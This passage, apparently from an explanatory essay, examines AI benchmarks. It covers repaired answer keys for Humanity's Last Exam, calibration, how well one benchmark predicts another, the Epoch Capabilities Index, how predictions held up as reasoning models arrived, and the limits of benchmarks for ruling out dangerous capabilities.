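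Some of the changes are debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task is to give the average share of the draft that is accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because chips do the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%. An engineer could defend either answer, since the new one is correct in theory and the original describes real hardware.

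The repaired questions also seem easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on them but, by the same arithmetic, only about 24% on the unrepaired questions. This would be expected if easy questions had passed the filter because their keys were wrong. However, AI models helped with the repairs, and one of them was given earlier models' answers, so some of the new keys may reflect the answers models tend to give. The unrepaired questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which may have wrong keys that lower the scores.

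The repairs raised the scores of seven models by about 8 to 12 points on the whole text-only exam, but didn't reverse the order of any two. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, rising from 40.4% to 48.2%. The original exam was therefore a reasonable guide to which model was better, but it understated how many of the questions the models could answer.

As with GPQA, errors in the answer key limit how high a model can score. The limit is about 85% if 15.4% of the answers are wrong, and about 75% if a quarter are. The makers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach this limit.

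### Confidence in wrong answers

The exam also asks models to state how confident they are in each answer, from 0% to 100%. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. To measure the error, the testers group a model's answers by stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = √( Σ (nᵦ / N) × (accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ)² )

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The other two terms are group b's share of right answers and its average stated confidence.

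GPT-4o answered only 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%, so its stated confidence must typically have been about 90% even though nearly all its answers were wrong. GPT-5's calibration error was lower, at 50%. A model's stated confidence on such questions is therefore a poor guide to which answers a user needs to check.

The filter makes these figures worse than they would be on ordinary questions. Suppose a model claims 80% confidence on ten questions and gets eight right, which is perfect calibration. Only the two it failed can enter the exam. If it gives the same answers with the same confidence, its calibration error on those two questions is 80%. The figures therefore don't show that models are this overconfident in general. But the filter can't be the whole explanation, because some later models that had no part in it also did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for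 example, had a calibration error of 72%.

Wrong answer keys add to the problem, because they penalise a model for being confident in a correct answer. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% on the questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or the key, and from 45% to 36% on the whole text-only exam. Repairing faulty wording also raised the models' confidence by about 2 to 11 points, which suggests that they had partly detected the faults.

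### What a high score would show

The *Nature* paper says that high accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam would demonstrate advanced scientific knowledge and expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers. It would not by itself show that a system could do research on its own or was an artificial general intelligence. This claim is much narrower than the exam's name, which suggests that a system that passed would need no further tests. After the introduction, the paper uses only the abbreviation of the original name.

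The term "expert-level" needs some care because the paper gives no score for human experts taking the exam. No single person could know hummingbird anatomy, Palmyrene script and advanced mathematics equally well, so a model that scores 50% may know far more than any one expert across all the subjects but less than a specialist in each.

The overall score also depends heavily on mathematics. A gain of 10 points in mathematics raises the overall score by about 4 points, while the same gain in chemistry, which makes up 7% of the exam, raises it by less than 1 point. The chemistry score is a better measure of whether a model has improved at chemistry, but it is based on only about 175 questions, in a field where the answer keys are disputed.

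## How well one test predicts another within a regime

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even if the tasks look unrelated. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. A rank correlation of 1 means the models finish in the same order on both tests, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

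In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu found a similar pattern using a July 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. The data cover twelve benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and 421 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the better of two models on one test is also better on another about four times in five.

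### What factor analysis does

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general ability. Factor analysis is the statistical method that grew out of this idea. It treats each test score as the sum of a part that depends on a shared, unobserved factor and a part specific to that test. With a single factor, this is

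score on test j = λⱼ × factor + specific part

The loading, λⱼ (lambda), measures how strongly test j is linked to the factor. If all quantities are on a standard scale, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analyst starts from the observed correlations and looks for loadings that would produce them. If one factor can't reproduce the correlations, the analyst adds another.

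Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, including variation specific to single tests. In Zhu's data, the first component accounts for 79.4% of the variance. This adds little to the mean correlation of 0.79, because if all twelve benchmarks had the same correlation r with each other, the first component would account for (1 + 11r)/12 of the variance, which is 81% for r = 0.79.

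To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the components with those from tables of random numbers of the same size. On a scale where each benchmark contributes 1 unit of variance, the first component has 9.53 units, above the 1.79 that the first component of a random table rarely exceeds. The second has 0.91, below the corresponding limit of 1.57. By this rule, the data support just one factor.

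A model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in this leading factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu doesn't regard the date trend as an error to remove, because newer models really are better.

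### Predicting results from other results

A correlation describes scores that are already known. A stricter test is to hide some results and predict them from the rest.

Early attempts to predict benchmark scores used training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that compute predicts scores moderately well. Prediction was especially hard when models still scored near the bottom of a benchmark, because their scores had not yet begun to rise steeply. Compute is also an imperfect basis for comparing models from different developers, since some developers get more ability out of the same amount.

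Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with a few abilities estimated from ordinary benchmarks. They took 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes built in much the same way. One component captured nearly 80% of the variation in the scores, and three captured about 97%. They then predicted the score P on another test from the three components S₁, S₂ and S₃:

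ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Ruan and colleagues estimate α and the weights β₁ to β₃ from models whose scores on the test are known. Within a model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They therefore suggest that families share the same basic abilities and differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

For their main checks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equation to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which earlier researchers thought models learned suddenly at a certain size. With more models in the data, the scores followed a smooth curve, and the components predicted them much more accurately than compute did. They published their fitted equations in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models.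 The predictions were still accurate, even for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models at the time.

Ruan and colleagues have less evidence about agents. They held out the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one, and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were accurate, but three results are too few to establish how accurate such predictions usually are. The models also ran with simple prompts and harnesses, and the study left methods that use more computation when answering to future work. Its success is therefore evidence about prediction within one regime.

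Zhu used twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. On one of these four, GDPval, judges compare pairs of answers to professional tasks. Zhu predicted scores on each of the four "economic" benchmarks from scores on the other eleven, always for models that the prediction method had not been fitted to.

| Information used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
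| Mean score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |

Scores therefore provide a lot of information that release dates don't. But the eleven benchmarks included the other three economic ones, so the 77% doesn't show how well academic tests alone predict paid work.

Some of the largest prediction errors came from models run in an unusual way, with their reasoning switched off. In this mode, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6 27B did much better on GDPval than predicted. This may be because switching off reasoning lowers scores on academic tests more than it lowers the quality of professional work. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the top models on GPQA Diamond, did worse on GDPval than its other scores implied.

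### Why two tests of the economic benchmarks disagree

Under the rule for counting factors, the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own, yet three factors predicted them better than a single mean score did. Zhu argues that both results can be right because the two tests require different amounts of evidence. A pattern counts as a factor only if it explains more variance than chance would produce in a table of 96 configurations, and the second component fell well short of that. To improve a prediction, a pattern only has to reduce the error slightly but consistently.

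The three factors improved predictions only slightly. They reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 compared with predicting from the mean score, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. On Zhu's scale, always guessing the average score would give a mean squared error of about 1. The typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations, or by about 9%.

The improvement isn't specific to paid work either. Using three factors instead of one also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048. A single number therefore leaves out some information about the benchmarks in general, but this doesn't mean that paid work depends on a separate ability. The general result holds for the two linear prediction methods Zhu tried, but with two methods based on decision trees, using three factors increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree-based methods also fitted the data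 worse, though, and may need more than 96 examples.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

If one factor explains most of the differences between models, it should be possible to put them all on one scale, even models with no benchmarks in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

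They then fitted the item response formula to these scores, treating each whole benchmark as one item, as Zhu did in *The Price of Intelligence*. This gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope (its discrimination).

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, model B scores 50% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. A's capability then equals the easy test's difficulty, and B's equals the hard test's. If model C scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, its capability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder, so B is 4 units more capable than A.

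Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. It gives a range of plausible values for other models, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after adjustment to a common scale. Scores outside that range give little information about how far a model's ability is above or below a benchmark's difficulty.

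A benchmark's slope determines how large a change in the index a given change in score reflects. WeirdML, another benchmark, and the first version of ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI but about 35 on WeirdML, which has a gentler slope.

### What the index assumes

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is plainly not true. They made the assumption to see how well the simplest version would work. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted numbers explain an average of 81% of the variation, partly because those scores were among the data used to fit them.

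METR's time horizons provide a better check because they were not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the capability index and the logarithm of time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both. The line explained 85% of the variation among the remaining models. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks mostly involve software. However, most of these comparisons used very few models, and the held-out models were chosen at random rather than being the newest. The 85% result is therefore evidence that the index can fill gaps in existing data, but it doesn't show that the index can forecast future models.

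A single capability index predicts some scores poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than expected and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses "Claudiness" as a joking name for the second dimension in the data, a profile of strong coding but weaker vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that the index can also underrate a specialised model that excels in its field.

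The distances between models also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve, so the data don't show which shape is right. The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this problem with IQ. Rises from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are both 15 points, but nobody has shown that they are equal gains in intelligence.

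Developers might also inflate the index by preparing their models for well-known tests. To check this, Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks that leading developers report with recent ones that they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the average rate. This difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison would also miss any preparation that raised scores on both groups equally.

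### Why scores rise together

Some of the correlation comes from scale. Larger models with more training are usually better at many things at once, as the nearly straight lines within Ruan and colleagues' model families show. Zhu cites two other studies of this effect. Ilić and Gignac tested 591 models and found a correlation of about 0.6 between general ability and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns removed the estimated effect of scale from each score, which lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

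Developers also build models in similar ways. They train on much of the same public text, which covers both chemistry and programming, and quickly adopt each other's methods. Most sell general-purpose models and report results on a long list of tests, so they have reason to improve on all of them at once. The benchmarks are alike too, since most consist of self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. A model that is better at following instructions will score higher on nearly all of them.

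Comparing models from different years strengthens the correlation further because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. If release date accounted for half of the variation in scores on each of two tests, that alone would give the scores a correlation of 0.5. If their actual correlation were 0.79, the correlation among models released at the same time would be (0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.58. For a buyer choosing between two of this month's models, the one that scored higher on one test would then score higher on the other only about seven times in ten.

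Zhu notes that strong correlations are equally consistent with one underlying ability and with several abilities that improve together. The difference matters for prediction. Among children of different ages, shoe size predicts vocabulary quite well because both increase with age, but the correlation disappears among children of the same age. Likewise, if benchmark scores rise together because developers improve several abilities at once, a developer who works differently can improve one ability without improving another.

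In Ruan and colleagues' data, Microsoft's Phi-2, a small model from a family trained on synthetic data (text written by other AI models), solved 49% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test. Meta's much larger Llama 2 70B solved 30%. On XWinograd, a multilingual test with two options per question, Phi-2 scored only 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Llama 2 scored 82%. A prediction of Phi-2's XWinograd score from its programming score, based on the pattern in other families, would have been badly wrong.

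## What happened to predictions when reasoning models arrived

The arrival of reasoning models is the best-documented test of the claim that benchmark scores become poor predictors when developers change how they build and run AI systems. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and other developers followed within months. Researchers can date this change and define it by how the models were trained and run, without checking whether forecasts failed, and they have results on the same tests from before and after it.

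### What changed in training and use

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists three changes: developers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) more heavily, models began to write out their working at length, and developers let models use more computing power for each answer. These changes came within a few months of each other, so release dates can't show how much each one contributed.

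Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow an unusually clean comparison because they started from the same base model: V3, from December 2024, and the reasoning model R1, from January 2025. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the extra training for R1 took about 18% as much computation as all of V3's training. In a later Epoch AI table, V3 scores 133.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and R1 scores 139.7. The best non-reasoning models were gaining about 6 points a year, so the difference equals about 13 months of their progress. A forecast based on training computation alone would have missed nearly all of this gain.

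### Predicting ability from correct answers

The most direct test of prediction across the shift to reasoning models is *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by a team from the research programme LASR Labs and six other institutions, including the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers asked whether a benchmark is still useful once the best models answer everything correctly. Two models with perfect scores may have worked differently, and their transcripts, the full records of what each wrote and did, might show which is more capable.

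The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release, usually eight to a group, and used each group as the reference for predicting the next. An item counted as easy if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The rest counted as hard, and the researchers used them to measure each model's true ability, θ, with item response theory. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct answers to easy items, so they could not learn from a model's mistakes.

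The most successful method used a language model as a judge. It received two correct transcripts of the same task and had to pick the one from the more capable model. The judge was always one of the three strongest reference models, so it was never newer than the models being used as a reference. The researchers first had it compare reference models, whose abilities they knew, to see how its preferences varied with ability:

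ℓ = k(θ₁ − θ₂)

Here ℓ is the log-odds that the judge prefers model 1 to model 2, and k measures how sensitive the judge is to a difference in ability. The same relation can be used to estimate a new model's ability. Suppose the judge prefers the new model to a reference model with θ = 0.5 in 30 of 40 comparisons. The researchers add 1 to both counts to avoid infinite values, so ℓ = ln(31/11), or about 1.04. If k is 2, the new model's estimated ability is 0.5 + 1.04/2, or about 1.0. The final prediction combines many such estimates and pulls them towards the reference models' average, more strongly when the judge's preferences are unreliable.

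In one GPQA Diamond question, the task is to find the possible energies of a simple quantum system. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b recalled the standard result in a few lines, while the stronger GLM-5.2 wrote out a proof. The judge correctly preferred GLM-5.2, whichever transcript came first. But the proof gives the sum of two squared values as 1 when it is 2, and the judge missed this error. Its preference depended on the presence of a derivation, not on its correctness. This cue identifies the stronger model only as long as stronger models are the ones that write such derivations.

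### Results for late 2025 and early 2026

The researchers compared each method with a simple baseline that predicts the reference models' average ability for every new model. Saturated scores can't support a better prediction, because every model has answered the observed items correctly. For the 16 models of late 2025 and early 2026, the baseline's mean squared error was 1.37 and the judges' was 0.26. The judges' typical error was therefore about 0.5 units on the ability scale, compared with about 1.2 for the baseline.

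Three other methods did less well. One used simple features, such as transcript length and the number of hedging words, and had an error of 0.86. Another turned each transcript into a list of numbers representing its content, and a third had a judge rate single transcripts from 1 to 10. Both had errors of 1.01.

The judges' advantage was greatest in programming, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. In science and mathematics, the improvement was not statistically significant by the researchers' main test, which also penalises a method for being confidently wrong. The results for these two subjects also depended on how the researchers defined an easy item. When they counted only items that every model had solved as easy, the judges' error in science was slightly above the baseline's. The main result is therefore good evidence for long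 tasks with tools, but much weaker evidence for tests like GPQA.

### Results for the first reasoning models

The researchers repeated the test for earlier half-years in science and mathematics, where they had enough data. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Models predicted | Science, baseline | Science, judges | Mathematics, baseline | Mathematics, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.65 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
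| Late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Early 2025 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The largest errors, for both the judges and the baseline, were in mathematics in early 2025. The judges predicted mathematical ability well for the three of that period's eight models that were not reasoning models, with an error of 0.24. Their error for the five reasoning models was 6.20, and they underestimated all five by between 2.1 and 3.0 units.

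Reading the transcripts made the predictions for these five models worse than those of the baseline, which ignored the transcripts. The baseline's errors for all eight models add up to about 27. Even if all of that error came from the five reasoning models, the baseline's average error on them would be 5.5, below the judges' 6.20.

The extra text was part of the problem. When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, the error fell to 3.37, though with five models a fall of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.16). In the later periods, hiding the reasoning made predictions worse, raising the judges' error from 0.27 to 0.94 in science and from 0.18 to 0.62 in programming. By then the reference group also contained reasoning models, so the researchers could calibrate the judges on text of this kind. The judge for mathematics in early 2025 was Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model,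 and the researchers had calibrated it only on models that didn't produce such text.

The method based on simple features did far worse. Its error in mathematics was 578, equivalent to a typical miss of 24 units, although the abilities of all the models in the study lie within about 6 units of each other. This is probably because the researchers fitted its formula to short answers and then applied it to transcripts longer than any of them.

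These results don't support the strong version of the claim that old evidence becomes worthless after a change of regime. In science, the judges' error in early 2025 was still lower than the baseline's (0.65 against 1.16), although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Even in mathematics, the outcome depended partly on the judge, and averaging three judges' predictions gave an error of 2.75, below the baseline's 3.41.

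The samples are also very small. Three of the five reasoning models belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family, so they are not five independent cases. The study also tests a relation between ability and how a model works, which may be more fragile than the relation between ability and scores.

### Failures without a change of regime

The judges also failed to beat the baseline in mathematics in early 2024 and early 2026, and in science in late 2024, although no comparable change took place in those periods. A failed prediction alone therefore does not show that a regime has changed.

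In two of these cases, however, the judges' error matched the baseline's to two decimal places. This happens when a judge's preferences contain almost no information, because the predictions then fall back to the reference average. In the third case, mathematics in early 2026, the judges did somewhat worse than the baseline, but both errors were small. In early 2025, the judges had clear preferences that pointed the wrong way. That is more dangerous for anyone relying on the predictions, because when preferences contain no information, the method can at least show wide uncertainty.

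The results for late 2025 count against another possible explanation, that the new models were too far above the old ones. In mathematics, the late-2025 models typically differed from the reference average by about 1.5 units, only slightly less than the 1.8 units of early 2025, yet the judges' typical error fell from 2.0 units to 0.5. The researchers also found no sign in any of the four subjects that the judges' errors grew as models rose further above the strongest reference model, although the errors of all the other methods did grow.

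Distance in time did matter in science, the only subject in which the researchers tested longer gaps. When they predicted the models of early 2026 from progressively older reference groups, the error rose from 0.25 with references from late 2025 to 10.39 with references from 2023. The error also grew with distance when they predicted older models from newer ones. If greater ability were the cause, predictions of older, weaker models should not have suffered in the same way. A better explanation is that models made further apart in time differ more in how they work.

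The shift to reasoning models therefore seems to have made prediction unusually hard, but not impossible. References from late 2024, none of which were reasoning models, still gave better predictions than the baseline for the science abilities of early 2026 models, all of which were. After calibration on open models, the judges also beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, without access to the models' reasoning.

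Changing the task increased prediction error more, but only when short written answers were used to predict performance on longer tasks with tools. Transcripts from mathematics predicted programming ability with an error of 2.52, compared with 0.14 for programming transcripts and 2.14 for the baseline. In the other direction, transcripts from programming and cybersecurity predicted ability in science and mathematics about as well as transcripts from those subjects did.

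### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In earlier decades, inflation had tended to be high when unemployment was low, and some economists concluded that governments could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas published a general objection, now known as the Lucas critique. He argued that a relation estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour in response to the policy. In this case, once workers and firms come to expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, so it no longer reduces unemployment.

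AI developers know which tests buyers and journalists look at, and they choose training methods that raise scores on them. Those choices can break the past relationship between the scores and other abilities.

The parallel with Lucas's critique has limits. Reasoning models were a technical advance and not mainly a reaction to anyone's forecasts, so economists would probably call their arrival a structural break, a wider term for any change in the relations behind the data. Economists can also respond to the critique by trying to build their models on things that a new policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the technology that firms use. AI forecasters have no equivalent, because there is no accepted theory of how training produces ability. The critique explains why an old relation might fail, but not when a particular one will, or whether the resulting forecasts will be too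 high or too low.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a more exact way of describing what went wrong with the judges. A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | θ, group) = P(score | θ)

An arithmetic problem about baseball can break this rule because American pupils will find it easier than equally numerate pupils who don't know the game. The same mark then no longer indicates the same skill in arithmetic. Zhu found this kind of failure of invariance in single items, called differential item functioning, in several benchmarks.

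If one group's scores are too low by the same amount at every level of ability, adding that amount back makes the groups comparable. This doesn't work if the test also separates strong from weak members less sharply in one group than in the other, because the error then varies with ability.

The judges' errors on the five reasoning models look like the first kind. The underestimates were all between 2.1 and 3.0 units, so adding 2.55 to each prediction would leave none wrong by more than 0.45. The mean squared error would then be at most about 0.2, similar to the 0.24 for the models without reasoning. But nobody could have known the size of this correction without first measuring some reasoning models on the hard items. The five models were also fairly close in ability, so we can't tell from them whether the same correction would suit much weaker or stronger ones.

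The idea is generally hard to apply to AI because there are few pairs of equally capable models to compare across groups. Psychologists often have hundreds or thousands of people in each group, so they can compare people of equal ability directly. AI researchers have a handful of models from each period, and hardly any non-reasoning model is as capable as the best reasoning models.

Measurement invariance also concerns whether a score means the same thing in two groups, not how quickly ability grows. A test can therefore still measure ability properly even if every forecast based on its past scores turns out wrong.

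### How GPQA survived the change

GPQA seems to be a test of this kind. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham gave it as an example of a benchmark that survived a change of paradigm. It was released before reasoning models, but he says it wasn't saturated until the winter of 2025, about two years after its release and more than a year after o1 appeared. He attributes this to the effort its makers put into checking the questions.

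After o1, GPQA still had room for higher scores and could still distinguish better models from worse ones, as ImageNet could when researchers gave it new pictures. This is good evidence that careful work can extend a benchmark's life, and it shows that a new way of training doesn't make every older test useless.

GPQA scores don't seem to have allowed anyone to predict the jump that came with reasoning models. A straight line through GPT-4's 39% and GPT-4o's 50.3%, plotted by release date, reaches about 54% by September 2024, when OpenAI reported 77.3% for o1. The two earlier scores come from different testers, but this could explain only a small part of the 23-point gap.

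The jump in scores with o1 was large in physics and small in biology, so the same total score could reflect different mixtures of knowledge and reasoning before and after o1. This possible shift in meaning did little harm to comparisons between earlier and later models, because the later models scored so much higher.

### A steeper slope on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI took the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at each date from late 2021 to the end of 2025 and fitted a line with one bend. The line rises by 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 points a year after it, an increase of 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%. The 90% interval is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old pace.

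The best estimate for the date of the bend is 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The 90% interval ends on 19 August, also before the release. Progress may have sped up before reasoning models arrived, but the method could also have produced the early date. The two parts of the fitted line have to meet, so the line can't jump. If the best score jumps in September, the closest fit is a line that starts to climb more steeply some months earlier.

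Epoch AI therefore allowed for a jump in its April 2026 report. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, checked how well each predicted later results, and repeated this as they added more data. They used four measures: the index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. On the first three, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the results almost as well, so it is unclear from the data whether there was a sharp break or a gradual speed-up.

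Two simple forecasts on the index show how much the change mattered. Each extends a straight line through the scores of two leading models to predict the best score ten months after the second model. The index values come from Epoch AI's later table.

| Line through | Date predicted | Predicted score | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | April 2025 | 132.5 | 147.1 (o3) |
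| o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) | June 2026 | 162.4 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |

The first forecast spans the arrival of reasoning models and is almost 15 points too low. With the steeper pre-bend slope of 8.3 points a year, it would still be 10 points too low. The second forecast covers only the period after their arrival and is almost exactly right. Some of that accuracy is luck, because the estimate for Claude Fable 5 has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Both forecasts also rely on hindsight, because Epoch AI calculated all these values after reasoning models arrived, using scores from both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

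This hindsight also makes the scale's success less impressive than it looks. Epoch AI recalculates benchmark difficulty and model capability together whenever new results arrive, so old and new models can fit on one scale partly because the calculation puts them there. METR's time horizons offer a partly independent check. Epoch AI found that their growth sped up too, but by 40% and from October 2024.

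The first reasoning models gained less on METR's tasks than on the index. On the index, o1 scored about 8 points above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than a year of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models. METR estimated time horizons of 39 minutes for o1 and 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. Even if reasoning and non-reasoning models can be placed on a single scale, a single score doesn't show that the new training helped more on some tasks than on others.

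Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. But the three measures on which progress did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

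In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but real data are less clear. More than a year and a half after the pace changed in 2024, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the change still covered 17 months.

A striking new ability does not reliably signal a break in the trend either. Burnham compares the arrival of reasoning models with two other jumps, one around GPT-4 and one when coding agents started to work well. The best score on the index kept rising in a straight line after coding agents took off, although their arrival felt to many people like another break. Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, and extending that line would still have given a good forecast.

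## Ruling out dangerous abilities and forecasting automated AI research

The forecasts on the Epoch Capabilities Index used old scores to predict new scores. Companies and governments also use benchmarks for two harder purposes. One is to show that a system can't do something dangerous, which requires an upper bound on its ability. The other is to estimate how soon AI systems will do AI research themselves, which requires a forecast about work that most benchmarks leave out. Automated research would also change how developers build AI systems, so the forecast has to stay accurate as those methods change.

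### What the four tests leave out

A research project or a serious cyberattack can take weeks, but the tasks in the four benchmarks are mostly short problems that someone else has chosen and knows how to mark. The benchmarks also test one system at a time, while a developer or an attacker can run many agents together.

METR's tasks are longer but have similar gaps. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for judgment. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

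These gaps can make a low score falsely reassuring about dangerous abilities, because a group of agents working for weeks might do harm that a single agent couldn't do in an hour. A high score can also make automated research look closer than it is, because it doesn't show that a model can choose a good problem or recognise a dead end, which may be the hardest parts of research to automate.

### Upper bounds in safety decisions

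Developers' safety policies name abilities that would require stronger safeguards, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. To show that a model lacks such an ability, a developer picks a test that should be easier than the dangerous task. If the model fails the test, it presumably can't do the dangerous task either.

This reasoning works only while models fail the easier test. Once a model passes, the developer can no longer use the test to rule out the dangerous ability, though passing doesn't show that the model has it.

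In earlier models, Anthropic's tests had ruled out the abilities that its policy calls ASL-4, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests in February 2026. Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

The 16 researchers knew the work and could try the model on it, which is an advantage over any benchmark. But they were judging their own employer's product, and outsiders can't check their reasons. The question also set a high bar, since a model could greatly speed up research without being able to replace even one researcher.

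A METR researcher who discussed this case in early 2026, in a personal capacity, expected that if progress continued at the same pace, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best systems by mid-2027. Harder tests are possible but expensive. For 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, having two people attempt every task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. The new tests might also be saturated before they were finished.

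### How METR's time horizon works

METR's time horizon was supposed to last longer than an ordinary benchmark because its scale has no maximum. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the first version combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The time skilled people need serves as a common measure of difficulty.

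METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In the notation of item response theory, the model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon, h, and a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the human working time, t:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ln h − ln t)))

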